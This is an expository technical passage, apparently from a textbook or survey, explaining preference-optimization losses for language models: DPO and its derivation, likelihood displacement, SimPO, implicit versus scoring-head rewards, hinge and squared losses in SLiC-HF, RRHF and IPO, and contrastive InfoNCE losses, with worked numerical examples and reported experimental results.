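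r(x, y) − β ln (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over the responses that π generates. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β makes drifting more expensive.

The policy that maximizes this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the normalizing term Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. To check this, solve the formula for the reward:

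r(x, y) = β ln (π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β ln Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss, −ln σ(Δ), with the score gap

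Δ = β ln (π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

The four-response example shows the cancellation. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 25%, and β = 1. Then Z is 3.09 and ln Z is 1.13.

| Response | Reward | Best policy's probability | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 60% | 0.87 |
| B | 1.0 | 22% | −0.13 |
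| C | 0.5 | 13% | −0.63 |
| D | −0.5 | 5% | −1.63 |

Every implied score is 1.13 below the reward, so all the gaps are the same as before.

For each pair, the loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with strength β(1 − σ(Δ)), which is the Bradley-Terry push multiplied by β. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so Δ is zero and the push is equally strong for every pair.

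In the original experiments, which used models with up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning with PPO. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

### Assumptions beyond Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model describes only how scores produce preferences. DPO also assumes that the developer wants the policy that is best under the KL penalty, with a β fixed before training. Because β is part of the DPO loss, changing it means training again, whereas in RLHF a developer can train one preference model and then try several penalties.

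The choice of β strongly affects the model's behaviour. On the pair where 70% of judges prefer one response, the calibrated gap is still 0.85. If the reference model finds both responses equally likely, a model trained with β = 1 writes the majority's choice 7 times for every 3 times it writes the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. The preference probability is calibrated for both values, but the language model's own probabilities match the judges' votes only when β = 1. RLHF has the same optimum, so this effect comes from the objective it shares with DPO.

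The derivation also requires the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability, and the trained model to be able to represent the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that implied scores can express any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. The implied scores also have a fixed zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. However, the proof allows π to be any probability distribution, and a real network can produce only some of them.

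*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines what happens when the network can't express the true reward. DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The resulting model can reverse some preferences or get a lower average reward than the model it started from. According to the paper, this can't happen in two-stage RLHF, though that guarantee requires an accurate reward model.

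### When the chosen response becomes less likely

A preference model with a scoring head can raise the scores of all good responses at once. DPO instead adjusts a language model's probabilities, which must add up to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers that of others. The loss doesn't control which others fall, because it depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

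The following example compares two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

| | Before training | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Rejected response | 10% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| All other responses | 80% | 59.2% | 94.9% |
| Score gap | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The loss is the same for both, although the chosen response is four times as likely as before in one and half as likely in the other.

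DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected responses while widening the gap between them. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on a 410-million-parameter model lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35. The gap therefore grew by 14.45, even though the chosen responses became about 150,000 times less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual responses over four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with a modified loss that holds a response closer to the reference model as its probability falls.

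Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers, so neither long responses nor conflicts between training examples are necessary to cause it. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

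The explanation starts from the model's last layer, where each word's raw score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the first vector minus the second. Suppose "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −1). The difference is then (0, −1), and adding it to the hidden state lowers the raw score of "Never" by 1, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1. Once "Yes" is more likely than "Never", further steps reduce the probability of "No". In real training the word vectors change too, so the effect is less simple, but subtracting two similar vectors still removes most of what they have in common.

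For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states across each response and score similarity as the inner product of the two sums, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the most similar pairs and gained probability in the least similar ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

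With sufficiently different pairs, the probability of the chosen responses rose, so it does not always fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a claim that the fall is inevitable. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. The average log-probability of the chosen responses therefore has to fall if they are typical of what the reference model writes, but a particular set of chosen responses need not be typical.

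*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers another explanation, tracing the problem to the updates that lower the rejected response's probability. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely response tends to move probability to whatever output is already most likely under the model, which researchers call the squeezing effect. The two explanations are compatible, since both depend on where the lost probability goes.

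A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always harmful. DPO has improved many chatbots, so the lost probability must often go to answers that are at least as good. But the fall can be harmful in safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set and trained models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training pairs were very similar. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

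Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses (after a correction for length) prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. A common alternative adds the negative log-probability of the chosen response to the loss, so that the model also learns to imitate that response. This also prevented the drop but raised refusals less, and it doesn't make the scores of the two responses move apart evenly. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which combined such a term with a length-normalized version of DPO, the chosen responses' implied score stayed between −0.072 and 0.052 while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2.

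### SimPO

A language model generates text from π alone, without using the reference model, so a correct implied ranking doesn't guarantee that it will write the better response. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%, and DPO changes these to 2% and 5%. The score gap is 1.39β, which is positive, so the implied ranking is correct, but the model is still 2.5 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

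Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found a similar mismatch in a model trained with DPO. Among the training pairs that its implied scores ranked correctly, the chosen response had the lower average log-probability per token in almost half. They therefore use that average as the score and drop the reference model:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) ln π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total. If each token has a probability of 50%, a response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139, but the average is −0.69 for both.

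SimPO also uses Llama 2's loss with a target margin, −ln σ(Δ − γ), but gives every pair the same margin γ. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2.0 and 2.5. With γ = 1 and β = 2, the gap reaches the target margin when the chosen response's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as likely as the rejected response's. The 70% pair again settles at a gap of 1.43. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) confirms algebraically that SimPO is a different objective from DPO rather than a rearrangement of it.

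Meng and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they had fine-tuned on chat data ("base") and from Mistral's own instruction-tuned version ("instruct"). The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length only on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
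|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO, target margin of zero | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO, no length normalization | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |

The target margin added almost five points on both benchmarks for the base model but about one point or less for the instruct model, a small difference for benchmarks of 805 and 500 questions. Length normalization mattered more, since without it the model wrote long, repetitive text. Even with no target margin, SimPO beat DPO in all four columns, so most of its advantage on the instruct model came from the change of score.

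Increasing the margin γ kept improving the accuracy of the implied scores on held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. It also reduced the average log-probability of the chosen responses. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor criterion for choosing γ when the aim is a better language model.

Dropping the reference model cut training time by roughly 20% and peak memory by about 10%, but it also removed the explicit penalty for drifting from that model. A small learning rate and varied data kept the drift modest in these experiments, though Meng and colleagues warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text gets worse.

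### Implied scores and scoring heads

A DPO-trained model can also serve as a preference model for responses that nobody has judged. Some developers use it this way in iterative DPO, where the model generates new responses, a preference model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. The original DPO experiments did not establish how well the implied scores rank unfamiliar responses.

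*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implied scores with preference models that have a scoring head. Both types were trained on the same data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, neither type had a clear advantage. On data from other sources, the models with a scoring head were more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. Across five settings with unfamiliar prompts or responses, the implied scores were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

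The difference affected later training. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised a 2-billion-parameter DPO model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 10.09% to 13.86% with labels from the scoring head, and to 11.13% with labels from the implied scores.

In a later paper, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that implied scores depend too heavily on the exact words in a response. Their analysis holds the network's hidden states fixed and trains only the last layer. With a scoring head, one training pair changes the score of a new response by

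learning rate × (1 − σ(Δ)) × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is the hidden state for a prompt and response. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains score too, even if it shares no words with the original.

Implied scores are computed from a last layer that has a separate vector for each token. Suppose all responses are one token long and the training data marks "Yes" as preferred to "No". The update changes only the vectors for those two tokens. The vectors for "Sure" and "Never" stay the same, so their scores remain equal and can't be used to rank one above the other.

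With longer responses, training on a response can even lower the implied score of its paraphrase. Raising the probability of one word lowers that of its alternatives in the same context, and a paraphrase consists largely of such alternatives. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Models with a scoring head and models with implied scores both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring head was still 100% accurate, but the implied scores were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

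Six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were then trained on ordinary preference data, either general chat from UltraFeedback or mathematics problems from RewardMATH. "Same meaning, new wording" includes paraphrases and translations for the chat models, and a different set of mathematics pairs for the mathematics models.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
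| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same meaning, new wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Same type of task, new wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results with new wording fit the proposed mechanism, especially for mathematics. Razin and colleagues also use this mechanism to explain the ten-point difference on new UltraFeedback pairs, where answers often resemble training answers in meaning but not in wording. Lin and colleagues had found no such difference on familiar data.

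It is harder to explain why implied scores do better on mathematics and code after chat training. This result also contrasts with the earlier comparison, where the scoring head did better on nearly all unfamiliar data, though most of that data was still chat or summaries. Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future research.

They did test another explanation for the weakness of implied scores, which is that a DPO-trained model has to generate responses as well as judge them, and generating a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one. But the implied score measures only how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, so a response can score well even if the model would almost never write it. With β = 0.1, a score of 1 requires a response to become about 22,000 times as likely as before. If its original probability was one in a trillion, its new probability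 is still only about one in 45 million.

The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but hard to find. Implied scores separated correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the scoring head, although the same model generated no correct routes.

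## Hinge and squared losses

The hinge loss and the squared loss each contain a target for the score gap, and neither pushes a pair further apart once its gap has reached that target. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such point, because −ln σ(Δ) keeps falling however large the gap becomes. With a target margin m, the losses on a score gap Δ are

hinge: max(0, m − Δ)

squared: (Δ − m)²

In 2023, Google researchers brought the hinge loss into preference training for language models with SLiC-HF, and the squared loss with IPO. Like DPO, both methods train the language model directly on preferences.

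The table shows the two losses for the four-response example, with a target margin of 1. A positive push widens the gap and a negative push narrows it.

| Chosen, rejected | Score gap | Hinge loss | Hinge push | Squared loss | Squared push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| A, B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
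| B, D | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| A, D | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | −3 |

Under the hinge loss, only the misranked pair affects training. The squared loss is as high for the correctly ranked pair (A, D) as for the misranked pair (C, B), because both gaps are 1.5 away from the target.

### Ranking support vector machines

The hinge loss on pairs comes from support vector machines, classifiers that separate classes by the widest possible gap. *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) extended the idea to ordered categories such as grades of relevance. Its method gives each item a single utility value and needs no probability model of the judge, such as the Bradley-Terry model.

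*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) used a similar method to learn from clicks. Suppose a user sees ten search results and clicks the first, third and seventh. If the user read from top to bottom, the third result was more attractive than the second, and the seventh more attractive than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. That gives five preference pairs without extra work from the user.

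The score is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of words that the query and the document share. Finding the weights w that order the most pairs correctly is NP-hard, so Joachims allowed each pair i to miss a gap of 1 by some amount ξᵢ ≥ 0 and minimized

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to Δᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every pair. The smallest ξᵢ that meets the constraint is max(0, 1 − Δᵢ), which is the hinge loss. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima. Joachims reports that the method adapted a search engine to one group of users and outperformed Google for them after a couple of hundred training examples.

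Pairs whose gap exceeds 1 contribute nothing to the solution, so a developer could delete them all, retrain and get the same weights. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, because their final weights depend on the path that training took. At any given step, though, pairs beyond the margin still contribute nothing to the update. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each training pair influences a model's loss on validation pairs, and under the hinge loss that influence is exactly zero for a pair beyond the target margin. The pair can affect training again if a later update shrinks its gap below the margin.

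### Why the target margin needs a fixed scale

A target margin of 1 is a weak constraint if the model can scale up its scores freely. Suppose training has raised C's score to 1.1 in the four-response example, so that all six pairs are in the right order and the smallest gap is 0.1. The hinge loss on (C, B) is still 0.9. Multiplying every score by ten reduces all six losses to zero without changing the order of the responses.

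The term ½‖w‖² prevents this in a ranking support vector machine, because doubling the weights doubles every gap but quadruples the penalty. With this term, the target margin of 1 is arbitrary, because training with a target margin of m and a constant C gives the same ranking as training with a target margin of 1 and a constant C/m. The scores differ only by a factor of m. The scores of a preference model with a scoring head also have no built-in unit, so the effect of m depends on weight penalties, the initial scale of the scores and the length of training.

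If the score is the log-probability ln π(y|x), as in SLiC-HF, a gap of 1 means the model is e (about 2.7) times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a different version under the same name, available in the TRL training library, which replaces the log-probability with DPO's implied score. With β = 0.1, as in the guide's example code, a target margin of 1 requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

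### SLiC-HF

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained language models with the loss

max(0, δ − ln π(chosen) + ln π(rejected)) − λ ln π(y_ref)

with a target margin δ of 1.0. The second term raises the probability of a reference text, y_ref, which is either a human-written example or the best of the model's own samples. It keeps the model close to its starting point without a second copy in memory. The "calibration" in the method's full name, sequence likelihood calibration, means giving better responses higher probabilities. It has nothing to do with matching predicted preference probabilities to observed frequencies.

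The experiments used Reddit posts and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. In the direct version, the researchers trained a 770-million-parameter model on those pairs. In the other version, the model wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament, with each of the seven matches giving one training pair. The researchers also tried a pointwise model that labels each summary "Good" or "Bad". It agreed with 71.3% of held-out human choices, compared with 73.2% for the ranking model, which reads both summaries together.

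The ranking model then judged how often each trained model's summaries beat the human-written ones.

| Training | Words per summary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More fine-tuning on summaries that people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on human pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on samples, pointwise labels | 38.4 | 82.4% |
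| SLiC-HF on samples, ranking model's labels | 38.0 | 86.2% |

The last figure is probably inflated, because the same ranking model chose the training pairs and judged the results. But human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. On 100 posts, they chose its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and each of the two fine-tuned models' summaries 5%. Using 64 samples per post instead of eight hardly helped, while an 11-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 96.1%.

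Zhao and colleagues also compared their small model with a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained with PPO. Raters preferred SLiC-HF 66% to 34% when the ranking model labelled the pairs. With the pointwise labels, the split was 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were four or five words longer, and the two methods performed similarly after correcting for length. SLiC-HF needs about a quarter as much memory for model weights during training, because PPO keeps four models loaded.

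These results show the value of training on rejected responses as well as good ones. They provide less evidence about the effect of the hinge shape, since no run replaced the hinge loss with a logistic loss.

The use of raw log-probabilities may also explain part of the growth in length. Every extra word lowers a summary's log-probability, so when people prefer the shorter of two summaries, the gap often already exceeds 1 and the pair has no effect. When they prefer the longer one, the loss is large, so the pairs that affect training are mostly those that favour length. In the direct version, summaries kept getting longer throughout training, and Zhao and colleagues had to pick an earlier checkpoint. They suspect a different cause, which is that the summaries in the human preference pairs came from other models and differed from what their own model would write.

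### RRHF and a target margin of zero

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, removed the target margin. Their ranking loss adds up

max(0, score of the worse response − score of the better response)

over all pairs of responses to a prompt, where the score is the average log-probability per token. A second term trains the model to imitate the best response. BRIO, an earlier method for summarization, had used a target margin that grew with the distance between two responses in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues dropped it because results were good without it and tuning it took time.

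In the four-response example, the loss is 0.5 for (C, B) and zero for the other pairs. Rescaling the scores no longer changes which pairs are active, but the loss is now also zero when every response has the same score, even though the model has learned nothing. A separate scoring head could easily reach that solution by shrinking all its scores towards a constant. In RRHF, the imitation term counteracts this by raising the best response's probability.

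The RRHF paper trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model ranked six responses to each prompt, four sampled from Alpaca and two from the dataset. Alpaca's average score from that reward model was −1.18 before this training, −1.03 after PPO and between −1.03 and −0.96 after RRHF, depending on the sampling method. The best of four samples from Alpaca before this training scored −0.97 on average, so a single response after RRHF scored roughly as well as the best of four before it. In a human comparison with PPO, RRHF won 27% of the time, lost 25% and tied the rest.

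### Unanimous preferences and the logistic loss

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is motivated by a weakness in the logistic loss that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) describe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every judge prefers the first of two responses, the Bradley-Terry model can give that preference a probability of 100% only if the difference in reward is infinite.

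Under the RLHF objective, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, a reward difference g changes the log-odds between two responses by

h = ln (π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) = g/β

The KL penalty for drifting from the reference model is meant to keep h small. Raising β strengthens the penalty and shrinks h if g is finite. But if g is infinite, h is infinite for every β, so the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability.

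Judges seldom all agree, but small samples of them often do, and most pairs have only one label. If 80% of people prefer a response and a dataset records three judgments, all three favour it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected by unanimous labels because developers regularize that model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

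The argument applies to the end point of training, but developers usually stop much earlier. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps, but wanted a loss whose minimum is already close to the reference model.

### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a general objective for training the language model, which is to maximize the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL divergence. Here p is the probability that judges prefer the model's response to one from a comparison policy, Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ corresponds to β in DPO. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. This function goes to infinity as p approaches 1. IPO instead uses Ψ(p) = p, which never exceeds 1.

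For a pair of responses, the resulting loss compares h with 1/τ if judges prefer the first response and with 0 if they prefer the second. Each labelled pair counts twice, once in each order:

½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is constant, so IPO minimizes (h − 1/(2τ))², a squared loss with a target margin of 1/(2τ). Even a pair with unanimous preferences now has a finite optimal gap, and stronger regularization makes it smaller.

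Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and all judges prefer the first. The best IPO policy generates that response with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10. The best DPO policy generates it 100% of the time in all three cases.

IPO limits the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. A squared loss therefore doesn't by itself prevent the likelihood displacement observed with DPO.

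The target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss while the model still assigns the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 1% and the rejected one 10%. With τ = 1, the loss reaches zero when the rejected response is still about six times as likely. With τ = 0.1, it reaches zero when the chosen response is about 15 times as likely. Zero loss guarantees that every pair is ranked correctly only if 1/(2τ) is larger than the reference model's largest log-probability gap in favor of a rejected response. That requires a small τ, which may permit far too much drift on other pairs.

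### What each loss learns from a divided vote

When a share p of judges prefer the first response, the average hinge loss for gaps between −m and m is

p(m − Δ) + (1 − p)(m + Δ) = m − (2p − 1)Δ

For any majority, the average loss falls steadily as the gap grows to m. Beyond m, the majority's loss is zero and only the minority's loss, (1 − p)(m + Δ), remains, so the average rises. The average loss is therefore lowest when the gap is m, whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

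The average squared loss is

p(Δ − m)² + (1 − p)(Δ + m)²

Setting the slope of the expected squared loss to zero gives a gap of m(2p − 1), which is 0.4m for the 70% pair. The table compares the gaps for m = 1.

| Judges who prefer the first response | Bradley-Terry | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 | 1 |

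In the unanimous case, the hinge loss is zero for any gap of 1 or more, so training that starts from a smaller gap stops when the gap reaches 1.

When annotators disagree about two responses, minimizing the hinge loss gives the higher reward to the one the majority prefers, but the reward difference doesn't reflect how large the majority is. That is enough for best-of-n selection between the two responses, because only the order of the rewards matters there. In reinforcement learning, a near-tie would produce the same difference in reward as a near-consensus.

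The squared loss preserves the strength of preference on a linear scale, so the formula p = ½(1 + Δ/m) converts a score gap Δ into a probability. With m = 1, a gap of 0.4 correctly gives 70%, whereas the logistic function would give 60%. The linear scale fails when gaps add up. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each 70% of the time, the gap between A and D is 1.2m, for which the formula gives an impossible probability of 110%.

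The consequences are larger when the loss trains a language model directly. If the reference model gives both responses in the 70% pair equal probability, and β and τ are both 0.1, DPO's optimum makes the majority's choice about 4,800 times as likely as the other response, while IPO's makes it 7.4 times as likely. The TRL version of the hinge loss makes it 22,000 times as likely, whether the majority is 70% or 51%.

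### When a large gap deserves a penalty

Whether the squared loss should narrow the gap of 2.5 between A and D depends on what the gap represents. In a preference model with a scoring head, A may be far better than D. The human ranking puts two responses between them, but the loss sets the same target gap of 1 for (A, D) as for neighbours in the ranking. No set of scores can meet all these targets, because if A is 1 above C, C is 1 above B and B is 1 above D, then A is 3 above D.

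Across the six pairs, the squared loss is lowest when A, C, B and D score 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. The order is right, but neighbours are only 0.5 apart and the total loss is still 1.0. The hinge loss reaches zero with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. BRIO's target margins grow with distance in the ranking, which would remove the conflict for the squared loss. Squared error on ratings also avoids the conflict, because each pair's target is the difference between its two ratings.

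Under the squared loss, correctly ranked pairs can also outweigh mistakes. At a gap of 6, the loss pushes the two responses' scores together with a strength of 10, more than three times the push that corrects (C, B). A well-ranked pair can't have this effect under the hinge or Bradley-Terry loss.

The squared loss's penalty for overshooting the target is more useful when the gap measures how far a language model has moved from its reference, as in IPO. Each pair usually has one label, which might be wrong, and a large gap means the model strongly favours the response labelled as better. Narrowing the gap makes the model slightly less certain about one preference but keeps more of its original behaviour. The hinge loss protects less against large gaps, because it stops widening a gap at the target but doesn't reverse an overshoot caused by updates from other pairs.

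### Tests of IPO on small examples

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO without language models. In their main experiment, a policy chose among three actions, a, b and c, and the dataset contained one preference for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained DPO and IPO for 18,000 steps at several values of τ and repeated each run ten times. The DPO policy ended up choosing a at every value of τ, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, IPO's exact optimum assigns a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

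They also looked at actions that never win a comparison in the data. DPO reduced the probability of such an action to zero for every τ, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on τ. This case matters for language models because most possible responses appear rarely or never in a dataset, so a response can easily lose its only comparison by chance.

A last test used four actions with known win rates, including a cycle among the first three. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth action, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the first action's 99% win rate against the second.

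The explanation is doubtful. With equally frequent comparisons and full training, the Bradley-Terry loss also ranks actions by average win rate, which is 75% for the fourth action and about 50% for the first. The difference probably came from the sampling or the optimization. IPO also has the problems of Borda count, because its optimum depends on average win rates.

### The two losses in later work

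The most direct comparison of the hinge and logistic losses is still the 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues. The logistic loss matched the hinge loss on summaries and beat it in dialogue, which gives little reason to choose the hinge loss for quality alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless recommends the hinge loss as a simpler, faster and surprisingly competitive alternative to the logistic loss. SLiC-HF and IPO remain standard baselines for new methods such as AMaPO (2025).

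Some recent papers treat the logistic loss as a softened hinge. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), DPO approximates a hinge loss whose target margin is the reference model's log-probability gap, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. When the DPO loss is divided by β to match the hinge loss's scale, the two differ by at most 0.69/β. The target margin is negative when the reference model favours the rejected response. SLiC-HF instead applies a fixed target of 1.0 to the trained model's log-probabilities alone. *RePO* (2025) builds a preference loss around max(0, z), the function that gives the hinge its corner.

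*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) writes SLiC-HF and RRHF as a hinge plus an imitation term that raises the chosen response's probability. IPO has no imitation term. The hinge contributes its full gradient while the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is below the target, and none once the gap reaches it. Only the imitation term then remains, so training no longer directly lowers the rejected response's probability.

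Gaikwad sorted 33 preference methods by their algebra and found that SLiC-HF, RRHF and IPO each optimize something different from DPO. The classification is weak here because it requires the function applied to the gap to be strictly monotone, whereas beyond their targets the hinge is flat and the squared loss rises again. Gaikwad also describes IPO as encouraging the gap to exceed a fixed target, but IPO's loss penalizes exceeding the target as much as falling short by the same amount.

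## Contrastive losses

Contrastive losses train a model to pick out a positive example from among negatives. Researchers first used them to learn from data without labels. For example, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) trained a network to distinguish the true continuation of a speech recording from other snippets of speech. Their loss, InfoNCE, has since become standard for learning representations of images and text.

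Contrastive losses have two uses in preference training. Noise contrastive alignment trains a language model directly on rated or compared responses. Other methods keep the Bradley-Terry loss and add a contrastive term that changes the hidden states a preference model uses to compute its scores.

### InfoNCE

Given a context c, one positive example and N − 1 negatives, the InfoNCE loss is

−ln (e^(s(c, positive)) / Σⱼ e^(s(c, xⱼ)))

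where s is the model's score and the sum covers all N candidates. In preference data, the context is the prompt and the candidates are responses.

With one negative, this contrastive loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(Δ). With several negatives, it is the best-of-K loss that Ziegler and colleagues used. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also makes the same statistical assumption, independent Gumbel errors.

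The loss pushes each negative down in proportion to its softmax probability, so the highest-scoring negatives are pushed down the most. In the four-response example, with A as the positive, B receives 55% of the downward push. Many versions divide the scores by a temperature τ, and lowering τ concentrates the push on the highest-scoring negatives. B's share is 71% at τ = 0.5 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

### A score that depends on the negatives

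Although Bradley-Terry and InfoNCE have matching formulas, a Bradley-Terry score describes a judge's preferences, while the optimal InfoNCE score also depends on the distribution from which the negatives were sampled.

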